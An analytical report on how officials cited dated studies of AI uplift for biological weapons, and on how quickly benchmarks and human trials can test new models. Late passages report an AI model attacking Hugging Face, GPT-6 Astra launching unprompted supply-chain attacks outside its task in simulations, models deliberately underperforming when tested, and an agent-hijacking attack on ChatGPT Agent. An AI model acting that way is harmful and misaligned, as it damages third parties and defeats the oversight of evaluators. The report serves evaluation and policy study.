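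"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six, including the one on biological weapons. The paper stresses that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong. RAND's study wasn't among the seven, but a footnote cites it and OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 as "two recent studies" that found that language models do "not significantly increase access to information" needed for an attack.

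That summary changes RAND's result in two ways. RAND's judges scored written plans, not access to information. RAND also used "significantly" in the statistical sense, and its sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. A reader who takes the word in its everyday sense will think both studies found a small effect. The footnote omits the test dates, but that hardly mattered in February 2024 because GPT-4 still led Epoch AI's capability index.

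The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, published a report on open-weight models in July 2024. *Public Safety*, the chapter on weapons and cyberattacks, discusses tasks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and states that "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks" compared with information on the internet.

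The footnote to this sentence gives only a possible counterexample, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The agency cited neither RAND nor any other source in support of the sentence.

RAND's study does appear in five other notes in the same chapter:

| Note | What NTIA cited RAND for |
|---|---|
| 38 | It may be hard to monitor people who strip a model's safeguards |
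| 43 | Language models can produce information that might support making a weapon |
| 44 | It "remains unclear" how open models compare with closed models and search engines |
| 51 | Earlier evaluations may not cover all the available models |
| 52 | Making a weapon also takes expertise and laboratory equipment |

Notes 44 and 51 describe RAND's evidence fairly, but they are hard to reconcile with NTIA's "No current models" sentence. RAND tested two chatbots on planning one kind of attack, so the study couldn't have supported a claim about every model and four kinds of weapon, even if NTIA had cited it for that sentence. None of the notes gives the date of RAND's tests, though four give the report's full publication date.

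The claim would have been too broad even if RAND had run the tests that month. By the end of June 2024, the top score on Epoch AI's index was only 3.8 points above GPT-4's, equal to about three months' progress at the later pace. By that measure, the evidence was still fairly current if RAND had tested GPT-4, and less so if it had tested only weaker models.

On 7 August 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to California State Senator Scott Wiener about his AI bill, SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to test whether models that cost over $100 million to train could cause catastrophic harm, and to take reasonable steps to prevent any such harm. Lofgren wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

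She cited the paper by Kapoor and colleagues for that. Separately, she cited NTIA as recommending that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now. She summarized NTIA's recommendation accurately, although her footnote dates the report to 2014. She didn't mention RAND or the age of any test.

Lofgren's phrase "little scientific evidence" was literally true but incomplete. Her source, Kapoor and colleagues, had concluded that the research couldn't settle the question, so there was little evidence of safety either. They had also studied the risk added by releasing a model's weights, whereas Lofgren wrote about advanced models in general, and the bill covered closed models too.

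Her two sources were also less independent than they seemed. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, announced the paper while NTIA was collecting comments for its report, and NTIA later cited the paper twice in its discussion of cyberattacks. Both documents relied on RAND for their discussion of biological weapons, so treating them as separate evidence partly counts the same 12 teams twice.

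Business groups soon cited Lofgren. Two days after her letter, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) reported it among the objections to the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce later cited it in a footnote to a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom. To trace the U.S. Chamber's citation back to the experiment, a reader would have to find Lofgren's letter, the paper she cited, and a footnote in that paper.

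Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Lofgren repeated in *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data". None of this shows that her letter influenced the governor, let alone that RAND's experiment did.

### The bill's supporters had old evidence too

Wiener's (2024) reply to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, relied on both new and old sources. It cited a Bloomberg article from nine days earlier, in which an expert who had tested one of the models said that such tools had gone from "absolute crap a year ago to being quite good". If the expert was right, most of that improvement came after RAND's tests, which would have been a good reason to distrust RAND's older result. But this was one person's impression, without a comparison group, and Wiener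 didn't connect it to RAND.

Wiener also cited OpenAI's March 2023 safety document for GPT-4 and July 2023 Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Both are older than RAND's tests, but their age matters less because Wiener used them to show that developers considered weapons a potential threat, and a newer, stronger model would hardly make that concern obsolete. Neither source shows how much a model would help an attacker.

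In another letter against the bill, posted by NetChoice (2024), eight business and policy groups called the harms "entirely theoretical". They quoted what they called "the latest independent academic research", which had concluded that models like ChatGPT can't learn independently or acquire new skills, and therefore pose no existential threat. The letter cites a news summary of the research and doesn't identify the models tested.

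Including a test date wouldn't have fixed this argument, because a model can give a person help with a weapon by drawing on what it already knows, without learning anything on its own. The groups made a stronger point when they wrote that there were no real-world cases of someone using such a model to cause mass casualties, though that is weak evidence about what a newer model would make possible.

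### The opposite error in October 2023

On 16 October 2023, before RAND's project produced a null result, Mouton and colleagues published an interim report with their method and preliminary findings. They reported that chatbots could generate concerning text, but left the effect on a real attack to future research. The news site Impakter nonetheless opened its coverage by stating that AI "could help carry out a biological attack", and wrote that RAND's researchers had shown this.

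RAND's interim report couldn't show whether chatbots helped the teams, because it didn't compare teams with and without one. The final report followed 101 days later. RAND's main teams had probably finished before the interim report came out, so the headlines changed because journalists could now use the experts' scores to compare the two groups, not because the models had changed.

Coverage of the final report then overstated its findings in the other direction. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, had responded to the October report by asking whether someone with a chatbot's instructions could do the difficult laboratory work. RAND's January study provided no evidence on that question, because its teams wrote plans and did no laboratory work, but DailyAI wrote that the result "confirmed" his assessment. LeCun may well have been right about laboratory work.

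DailyAI quoted the January result under the title "Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack". "Current" limits the claim to models of that time but gives no date, so anyone who repeats the title a year later makes a claim about models that RAND never tested. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by putting "Mid-2025" in the title of their laboratory trial, which they published in February 2026. The *BioTIER* paper kept that date when it described the trial.

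The date of testing will matter more for the laboratory trial than it did for RAND's study. When Lofgren wrote, RAND's last main tests were about ten months old, and the leading score on Epoch AI's index had risen by 3.8 points since those tests. Someone who cited the laboratory trial as evidence about current models at the end of June 2026 would also have been relying on tests about ten months old, but the leading score had risen by 12.5 points in that time.

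### Hearings and reports since 2025

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, addressed the age of the evidence in *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse* (Esvelt, 2025), slides dated 27 May 2025 and posted on a California Assembly committee's website. He asked whether studies had found the uplift from chatbots to be small, and answered that this had "(arguably)" been true in early 2024. He wrote that models had since improved and could now search the web, and that OpenAI had raised its own assessment of the biological risk.

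By late May 2025, the leading score was about 21 points above GPT-4's, so he was right not to present RAND's result as current. His backup slides describe the designs of RAND's and OpenAI's studies but give only their publication dates, so a reader could still assume that RAND tested its chatbots in January 2024.

The slides also include early demonstrations of what models would reveal. One is a November 2023 MIT exercise with 20 students and researchers, apparently the same biological weapons study that Kapoor and colleagues had found incomplete. Esvelt said the exercise had no internet-only group. It can show that an uncensored model was more helpful than an ordinary one, but even when it was new, it couldn't have measured uplift over the internet.

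He was less careful with model answers from a red-team study by Gryphon Scientific, which he presented without naming the model or giving a test date. This is a smaller problem than an undated null result, but a legislator can't tell from the slides whether a bad answer reflects a weakness that developers have since fixed.

Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security relied mainly on benchmarks when she testified to a House subcommittee on 17 December 2025. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (Pannu, 2025), she told members that some models "now outperform expert virologists" on the Virology Capabilities Test, but she didn't name the models in the main text of her testimony. The test's creators had published that result about eight months earlier, around April, and it is still good evidence that models can answer such questions.

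She was right to be more careful with a negative result. She said that reasoning models did not outperform expert humans on Humanity's Last Exam "as of today", so someone reading this in 2027 will at least know which day she was describing.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (January 2026) states near the start that it summarises a roundtable held in June 2025. The leading score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 7.6 points between the end of that month and the end of December. The document reports experts' views rather than new test results, but the stated date lets a policymaker work out how old those views are.

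Fresh evidence about one danger can also make an undated claim about another seem better supported. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in summer 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell described OpenAI's disclosure, a week earlier, that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face. She then said that AI "can design viruses, toxins, biological weapons", without naming a model or study. The attack shows how a model behaved in a computer network, but it provides very little evidence about whether models can design a working pathogen.

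| Who used the evidence | Date of use | Evidence | Date of the evidence | Did the user give its age? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | 27 February 2024 | RAND's trial | Main tests August to September or early October 2023 | Publication year only |
| NTIA | July 2024 | RAND's trial | Same tests | Publication date only |
| Lofgren | 7 August 2024 | Kapoor and colleagues, who cited RAND | Same tests | No |
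| Wiener | 11 August 2024 | GPT-4 safety document | Published March 2023 | Publication date only |
| NetChoice | August 2024 | Academic research on ChatGPT-like models | Test date not given | Called it "latest" |
| Esvelt | 27 May 2025 | RAND's trial | Same tests as above | Publication date, and a warning that models had improved |
| Esvelt | 27 May 2025 | Gryphon Scientific's model answers | Test date not given | No |
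| Pannu | 17 December 2025 | Virology Capabilities Test | Published about April 2025 | Wrote "now" |
| Federation of American Scientists | January 2026 | Expert roundtable | June 2025 | Yes |

### Was it reasonable to rely on old evidence?

The best defence of citing RAND's trial is that, in February 2024, few studies had compared people with and without a chatbot. RAND's and OpenAI's trials were new, and it would have been strange for Kapoor and colleagues to leave them out. They also argued that information might not be the main obstacle to an attack, a point that doesn't depend on RAND's result.

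This defence was still fairly good in July and August. Researchers at Los Alamos were only beginning to assess GPT-4o, so NTIA and Lofgren couldn't have waited a few weeks for a better study. But on 18 March 2024, Walsh had already advised readers to treat both trials mainly as a guide to future research, because their limitations were too great for definitive conclusions. RAND's report also included a warning about later models.

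NTIA's choice of evidence was reasonable, but its wording was still flawed. It could have written "the few studies so far have not detected uplift" without waiting for new research, which would have matched its own statement that the comparison "remains unclear".

The correction probably wouldn't have changed NTIA's advice. NTIA's *Recommendations* states that there wasn't enough evidence to conclude either that restrictions on model weights were currently appropriate or that they never would be. The agency wanted the government to collect evidence, set thresholds for each risk, and act when a model crossed them. An inconclusive study can support this policy, because the policy doesn't assume that models add no risk.

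Lofgren's use of the evidence is harder to defend, because SB 1047 largely required testing. A lack of evidence is a poor argument against testing a model, even if it is a good one against banning it. NTIA itself recommended that the federal government encourage audits of some closed models, and require them where it had the authority. Lofgren's better objection, which didn't depend on the evidence of harm, was that standardised tests didn't exist yet and the bill would make companies liable based on guidance that nobody had written.

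Wiener replied that if legislators waited for standards to become completely clear, they would never pass anything. People could defend using old studies in the same way, since a government that waits for a result on the newest model will never have one. Both arguments are right that waiting for certainty prevents action, but neither is a reason to vote for or against the bill. Voting no on old evidence is also a decision, and a legislature may need to revisit it as soon as it would a law.

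Pannu's testimony suggests one way to do this. She asked Congress to have the official list of risky capabilities in specialised biological models reviewed at least every six months. A similar rule for general chatbots would still let the frontier advance about seven points between reviews, but that is much better than what *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* did in 2026, when it cited a study from summer 2023. By then, a lack of better evidence no longer justified citing that study, because larger trials and the paper by Brent and McKelvey were available. In 2024, two RAND researchers had already joined Pannu and colleagues in urging governments to move faster on testing, so RAND's null result was never a good guide to what its staff thought governments should do.

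Some decisions also depend less on which model is newest. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report from that August with nine measures against AI-enabled attacks, including controls on sensitive biological datasets, limits on access to weapon materials, and better public health preparedness. Controls on materials and better preparedness would also help against an attacker without a chatbot, so a legislature could reasonably adopt them before anyone had measured how much the latest model helps attackers.

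Decisions about open weights are harder to postpone, because a release is permanent. NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between an ability's appearance in closed models and its appearance in open ones. It also admitted that the government didn't yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, which made its advice to watch and wait less safe than it sounds. SecureBio has since estimated that open models trail closed ones in general capability by about four months, which is roughly how long RAND took to publish its results after the main teams had finished.

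## Which test methods are fast enough to keep up?

Automated tests are the only ones researchers can repeat on every leading model before another replaces it, which now happens about every seven weeks. SecureBio ran seven of its test sets on early versions of GPT-5.5 during eight days of access, whereas a laboratory trial takes most of a year. But an automated test measures what a model can do alone, and nobody has worked out how closely that corresponds to what a person could do with the model's help.

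### Cost and speed by method

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence on AI and biological risk in four tiers, from lowest to highest: theoretical arguments, computer-based tests of a model's abilities, trials with people in real laboratories, and actual attacks or near misses. SecureBio estimates that building a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a well-powered uplift trial costs millions. Running a finished benchmark on a new model costs a fraction of building it, though it can still be expensive for models that reason at length before answering. SecureBio builds benchmarks, so it has an interest in defending them, but it ranks laboratory trials above them.

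The table combines those figures with the timing of studies from earlier sections. Entries marked "roughly" are estimates.

| Method | Time to a first result | Time to repeat on a new model | Cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer benchmark | Roughly months, mostly to write and check questions | Roughly hours to days | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to build, far less to rerun | Whether the model knows the answers |
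| Open-ended test with an automated grader | Roughly months, including a sample that experts grade | Roughly hours to days | Cents to grade 48 answers, once the test exists | Whether the model can write a sound answer |
| Conversations with experts | About a week | About a week | 22 hours of expert time for GPT-5.5, plus preparation | Strengths and refusals that fixed questions miss |
| Computer-based uplift trial | Two months of testing for Zhang and colleagues, plus analysis | Roughly as long again | No published figure | Whether people do better on written tasks |
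| Laboratory uplift trial | Nearly eight months from first session to paper for Hong and colleagues, plus preparation | Perhaps once a year | Millions of dollars | Whether people do better at physical work |

Most of a benchmark's cost comes before its first use. Each trial, however, requires new spending on participants, supervision and analysis, so a second trial isn't much cheaper than the first.

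### The same questions for every model

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, many of them with images. To get a question right, a person or model has to pick all the correct statements from a list and none of the wrong ones, which is harder than choosing one answer out of four. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent, although they had internet access and answered only questions in their own specialities.

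Those expert scores don't have to be collected again when a new model comes out. SecureBio puts the same questions to the model at least ten times and averages the results. In June 2025, the highest score Ho and Berg could find was 43.8 percent, for OpenAI's o3. In April 2026, an early version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 percent, higher than any expert who had taken the test and about 8 points above o3, which came out a year earlier. Stronger general models have come out since April, so the top score may well be higher now.

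SecureBio reports a margin of error of 0.3 points for the GPT-5.5 score. This presumably measures how much the score varies between runs on the same 322 questions. Treating those questions as a sample of all practical virology questions would widen the margin to roughly 5 or 6 points. Two models can be compared more precisely than that if they answer the same questions, which is a good reason to keep the set fixed.

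The same version of GPT-5.5 scored 56.2 percent on SecureBio's molecular biology test and 53.2 percent on a set of 96 questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The older GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2 percent on the specialist set, excluding questions it refused. A single benchmark can therefore be misleading about which model is ahead. Cai (2025) explained in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that SecureBio designs each test to measure one ability and then combines tests to cover a particular kind of attack. If the likely attack changes, SecureBio can recombine the tests.

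RAND compared models across existing biology benchmarks in *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models* (2025). Ho and Berg used the paper's scores, along with others, to chart progress on the biology and chemistry parts of the WMDP benchmark. On most of the benchmarks they charted, models scored below human experts in early 2023 and clearly above them by mid-2025. Ho and Berg counted more than 30 models across RAND's analyses.

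*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight benchmarks, ten times each. At SecureBio's prices, a well-powered human trial for each of those models would have cost tens of millions of dollars.

### How a model grades another model's answers

Persaud and colleagues used RAND's automated grader to score laboratory procedures that 11 models had written. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, then tested several ways of grading on the same set of 48 questions. The simplest worked like this:

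1. Biologists with doctorates wrote the questions and a rubric for each, listing between 1 and 22 points that a good answer should contain.
2. A model answered the questions. In this test it was Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model.
3. Another model acted as the judge. It received the question, the answer, the rubric and the scoring scale in a single prompt, and returned a score with a short justification.
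4. The researchers compared the judge's scores with the average scores of three biologists who had marked the same answers.

The best judge, GPT-4.1, was off by 12 percent of the scale on average, or about one point on a question worth eight. The 95 percent interval for that error was 9 to 16 percent. Three research assistants with little training in biology were off by about 19 percent. Each took around four hours and cost $240, while GPT-4.1 took 16 seconds and cost 16 cents.

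Dev and colleagues' data can't establish their claim that the judge and the research assistants are equally accurate. In their most cautious analysis, the judge's error was 1.5 percentage points smaller, but the comparison could reliably detect only a gap of about 8 points, so this is another null result. The comparison was also with nonexperts, whereas a think tank mainly wants to know whether the judge can replace a biologist. Persaud and colleagues reported that their grader matched experts in preliminary work, but warned that they needed a more rigorous study to draw firm conclusions. The later report measured the judge's error more carefully, but it doesn't show how far a single expert would have been from the three-expert average, so the warning still applies.

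The choice of judge matters a lot. Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by 26 percent of the scale when it applied the whole rubric at once, and by about 16 percent when it checked one point at a time. More complex methods, such as using software to optimise the prompt, often made grading worse. Judge models can also favour their own answers, which would be a problem if GPT-4.1 were comparing an OpenAI model with a competitor's. A judge that does well on answers from Mistral-7B may be worse at finding the subtler mistakes of a frontier model. Dev and colleagues advise benchmark developers to check their graders against specialists before using them, and for a frontier model that check should include some answers from frontier models.

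Even with a fast grader, a report can come out late. When RAND published the study by Persaud and colleagues in June 2025, the two highest-scoring models in it were GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both more than a year old. The leading score on Epoch AI's capability index was by then about 20 points above either of theirs. Dev and colleagues based their costs on July 2025 prices, and RAND published their report in April 2026. SecureBio avoids most of this delay by updating a public dashboard as it tests new models, using the same settings each time.

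### Why speed has a price

Ho and Berg found that benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological risk tests, half of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. They doubted that many of the questions resemble real work. In one popular set, the model has to find artificial errors added to published laboratory procedures, but an attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative because it tests practical knowledge that is hard to find in print. It still involves no physical work, and as Cai noted, each question is a single exchange, whereas a person in a laboratory would go back to the model when something went wrong.

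Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that scores get too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. Cai described many of the biology tests as "pretty much saturated" by December 2025. Newer tests, in which the model operates software, can saturate too, since some models already have perfect scores on SecureBio's DNA design task. Anthropic called the Virology Capabilities Test saturated in 2025 because its model had passed the expert average, but Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, as the best score was still under 44 percent. Once models beat every available expert, there is also nobody left to compare them with. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* lists this among the most pressing gaps in the field.

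SecureBio replies that a benchmark usually lasts for a few generations of models, and that researchers can connect an old test to its successor by running some of the same models on both. It also says that even a saturated test can be a meaningful indicator. Its article doesn't explain how, but at least two uses are plausible. If a small open-weight model reaches the maximum score, an ability that only frontier models used to have is now available to anyone with a decent computer. If a new frontier model suddenly scores far below the maximum, it is probably refusing questions or deliberately underperforming. Neither use helps rank the best models. Researchers need harder questions for that, like those that Ellison and colleagues found still separate recent generations.

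A harder problem is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which SecureBio says researchers haven't conclusively solved. A developer could also have reason to keep a score down if a high one would trigger stricter rules. Leaked questions cause the opposite error, because a model that has seen the answers in training looks more capable than it is. Keeping the questions private reduces leaks, but then outsiders can't check whether they are any good.

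A low score can help rule out a danger, but SecureBio thinks wrongly ruling one out is far worse than raising a false alarm. So the result people most want from a quick test, that a model is safe, is also the one that needs the most checking.

### Testing in tiers

A sensible compromise is to run automated tests on every leading model and start a human trial only when the scores cross a preset mark. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* offers a precedent, presenting its 2024 study of GPT-4 as a possible "tripwire" for further testing. But that study was itself a trial with 100 people, which is far too slow to repeat every seven weeks. Lee and colleagues came closer to this approach in 2026, when their automated tests of AI agents led them to call for more targeted tests of the agents' design abilities.

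Suppose a think tank spends $300,000 on a set of benchmarks. Running them on a new model takes a week and costs $10,000. A human trial costs $2 million and takes nine months from the decision to the result. If 14 models take the lead over two years, which is close to the recent rate, the options cost:

| Plan for two years | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A human trial for every new leader | 14 × $2 million | $28 million |
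| One human trial a year | 2 × $2 million | $4 million |
| Benchmarks for every leader and one trial | $300,000 + 14 × $10,000 + $2 million | $2.44 million |
| Benchmarks for every leader and two trials | $300,000 + 14 × $10,000 + $4 million | $4.44 million |

The tiered plan is much cheaper than testing everything, but not necessarily cheaper than an annual trial. The think tank gets a result for each of the 14 models within a week or so, and a trial that starts when there is a reason to run it instead of on a fixed date.

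The trial still takes nine months. If a model crosses the mark on 8 March, the result arrives in early December, after about five other models have taken the lead. The mark therefore has to be lower than the score that would be worrying. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have recently risen by about 8 points a year, or 6 points in nine months, so a think tank that would be worried by 60 percent should start its trial at 54.

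The number 60 is made up, and choosing a real one is the weakest part of the plan because abilities can become useful quite suddenly. SecureBio gives the example of AI coding agents, which programmers adopted very quickly once they were good enough for ordinary work. It thinks it may be impossible to predict where that point is in biology. A think tank could hedge by using several tests and starting a trial if the score on any of them jumps.

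Before spending $2 million, it could also have a few experts question the model for a week to check whether the high score reflects real skill or leaked questions. Every few years, it should run a trial on a model that scored below the threshold, because otherwise it would never find out what its benchmarks had missed.

Someone also has to decide what to do during the nine-month wait. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out the danger. Ho and Berg thought this was largely justified, though they didn't think the existing tests provided strong evidence of danger. A government could follow the same rule and relax the protections if the trial results were reassuring.

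### Can an old trial make a cheap test more informative?

SecureBio hopes to find what it calls "correlates of uplift". The name comes from vaccine research, where scientists use an easily measured immune response to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. Researchers would similarly use a benchmark score, which is easy to measure, to estimate how much a model helps.

Researchers would find such a score by going through the chat logs from a trial and noting where the model helped participants or misled them. They would then find or write benchmark questions about those points and put only these questions to each new model. They could also check whether the gap in uplift between two models matches the gap in their scores.

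In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models gave participants wrong DNA sequences, a mistake that newer models would probably make less often. But participants would still have to get the right materials and do the laboratory work, so it isn't clear how many more of them would finish. A commenter on SecureBio's article made a similar point about this trial. Case studies of mistakes that newer models avoid have some value, but estimating a new success rate from them requires many assumptions.

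The calibration would be unreliable if based on one trial, because one trial can't show how much uplift rises with each extra benchmark point. Measuring that requires running the same trial with at least two models of clearly different ability and getting results precise enough to tell the models apart. The margin of error in Hong's trial is too wide for that, and a formula based on it would be just as uncertain.

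It could also fail because a benchmark score would not reflect changes in how well people get answers out of a model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, users often did worse than the same models working alone. Finally, developers may start training their models on questions like those in the benchmark, and a higher score would then no longer mean what it did at the time of the trial.

Calibration is still a reasonable idea, but the first few attempts should probably be used to choose which model to test in the next trial, not to replace that trial.

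### Faster human studies

Ho and Berg suggested that in-depth studies might be possible about every six months, but SecureBio expects safety researchers to manage perhaps one a year. Getting closer to six months would mean shortening preparation and analysis, because the laboratory work in Hong's trial took only eight weeks.

The most obvious way to save time is to reuse a protocol. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers guidelines for designing new trials and recommends that researchers record enough detail for others to repeat the work. A team that keeps its tasks, scoring and analysis code can start its next trial sooner and compare the results more easily with earlier ones. SecureBio reports that Active Site, the group behind Hong's trial, plans several follow-ups, which would be a good opportunity to try this. But published tasks can end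 up in a model's training data, so some details would have to stay private.

A standing pool of participants could also save weeks, since a large study may have to invite thousands of people, as Gupta and colleagues did. A think tank could screen volunteers and get their consent in advance, then call on them when a model crosses the threshold. The pool would constantly need new people, because someone who has spent eight weeks in a laboratory is no longer a novice.

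Researchers could add a new model to a trial that is already running, as medical platform trials do with new drugs. Hong's trial had about 77 people in each group. Testing a new model with a group of that size would take 77 more people if they shared the existing comparison group, instead of 153 for a separate trial. This works only if both groups do the tasks at the same time, because search engines and participants change.

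Another commenter on SecureBio's article proposed a study somewhere between a benchmark and a laboratory trial. Experts would write a laboratory procedure with or without a model's help, and an experienced practitioner would then test it in a laboratory. RAND's 2024 study included a similar comparison but no physical test. An automated grader could perhaps mark the procedures first, so that practitioners would need to test only a sample. Such a study would miss mistakes that participants might make when carrying out the procedure themselves, but it should be much easier to repeat than a trial in which every participant needs a laboratory bench.

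Publishing dated interim results would shorten the delay between the last session and the full paper. Hong and colleagues could presumably have counted their nine successes within days of the last session in August 2025 and published a short brief by October, four months before the full paper. Waiting until the last session is over also avoids the higher risk of a false alarm that comes from testing for an effect while participants are still working. With the usual 5 percent threshold, two evenly spaced looks at the data raise that risk to about 8 percent and five looks to about 14 percent, unless the researchers use a stricter threshold for each look.

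## What standing arrangements would let outside evaluators start sooner?

Outside evaluators could start much sooner if they settled access, staff, methods, funding and publication terms before a new model appeared. A standing arrangement would save time mainly at the beginning and end of a study, since the weeks in between, when people write plans or grow cells, would take as long as before. Government institutes and a few specialist testers already have parts of such an arrangement. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to let some testers work inside the company, though OpenAI's terms fell well short of what its chief executive had promised.

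### What can be settled before a model exists

| Settled in advance | What it shortens | What it can't shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Access to each new model | Negotiations with the developer | The test itself |
| Vetted staff and a pool of participants | Security checks and recruiting | The search for new novices after each trial |
| An approved protocol | Design and ethics approval | Redesign when models outgrow the task |
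| Steady funding | Grant applications and gaps between projects | The hours that participants and graders work |
| A secure computing system | Building chat windows, accounts and logs | Fresh security checks for models that act on their own |
| Publication terms | Disputes over redactions and sponsor clearance | Reading the finished text for errors and hazards |

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives an idea of how much time could be saved. Its sessions ran for 57 days and the paper came out 180 days later, for a total of 237 days, not counting preparation. With participants, tasks and an analysis plan ready, the team might have published a short brief six weeks after the last session, or 99 days after the first. At the average pace described earlier, the frontier would gain about 4 points on Epoch AI's index in 99 days, instead of almost 10 in 237, and the lead would change about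 twice instead of four or five times. If the developer had also given access six weeks before release, the brief would have come out about eight weeks after the model did.

Most of this time saving doesn't depend on the developer. A think tank can keep a protocol and a list of volunteers ready, have a reviewer on call, and buy access to a public model on the day it comes out. It needs the developer's consent to test a model in the weeks before release or to test a hosted model without safeguards.

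US procurement rules let the sponsor of a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) sign renewable agreements with it for up to five years, so the center can keep cleared staff and secure computers between projects. But the center has no right to test an AI company's unreleased models, and its sponsor may delay the final report unless the two agree at the start on what the center may release.

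### Arrangements that already exist

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built up its access one developer at a time. In September 2025 it described voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI. It signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind that December. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards. Its staff also reuse Inspect, a testing platform that AISI made public in April 2024, instead of writing a new system for each model. A newer tool stops a test once the estimate is precise enough.

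The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has similar voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example of how a continuing relationship can help even when the main test takes place after release. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user, and learned how the system was built. Its team later attacked the released version and found two security flaws. At first the team thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a technique that hijacks the agent, and the whole attack worked about half the time. A team that first saw the product on release day would probably have needed longer to develop this attack.

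RAND is building a standing arrangement that covers specialised biological tools, such as models that design proteins or predict how a virus might mutate. It doesn't rely on access to unreleased chatbots. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had earlier rated 57 of these tools for possible misuse, marking 13 "Red", for high concern, and 15 "Amber", for a closer look case by case. Those ratings reflected a single point in time, and RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a plan to keep them current. Automated web searches would find new tools, a language model would read their technical descriptions, and experts would review the ones that seemed to matter most. The public would see summaries, while trusted government users would get the details.

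RAND was still developing the observatory in June 2026. If it works, it should greatly shorten the time between a tool's appearance and the first expert look at it. But a rating based largely on a tool's description doesn't measure uplift, and it could miss an ability the developers never wrote down. The observatory would be most useful for screening tools to decide which ones deserve a proper test.

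For chatbots, the closest thing a think tank has to a standing role is RAND's *Canary* project with METR, which hasn't named a participating developer. National laboratories may be able to join CAISI's tests. Neither route gives a think tank or an FFRDC a published right to test each new model from a particular company.

### Two reports that took weeks

AISI published a report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026, 25 days after the model's rollout began. The report covered supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people install. The Next Web reported that Astra carried out such an attack, unprompted and on targets outside its task, in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

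AISI could be this quick because it had tested Astra before release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* discusses results from the institute that were already in OpenAI's safety document for the model, dated 3 September, so the report's publication lag was probably longer than 25 days. But someone deciding whether to install Astra in its first week could already read about the problem.

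METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in began without a standing arrangement. The attack ended on 13 July 2026, and the investigators visited OpenAI's offices three times between 29 July and 16 August, for six days in all. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another, and an unusually large allowance for running its models, which they used for the analysis.

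A laboratory trial couldn't have been completed as quickly as either report, however good its access. AISI tested software agents in a simulation, where researchers can run many copies at once, and Wijk and colleagues studied existing records. Hong's participants needed 57 days just to produce the data, longer than METR took from the end of the attack to publication.

The METR report also shows how hurry can affect an investigation. Three people couldn't read more than a thousand very long transcripts in the time they had, so they gave much of the work to AI agents they considered unreliable. Greenblatt later complained that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Until their third visit, the investigators also thought a word on the agents' message board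 referred to a project phase, but it was an agent's name.

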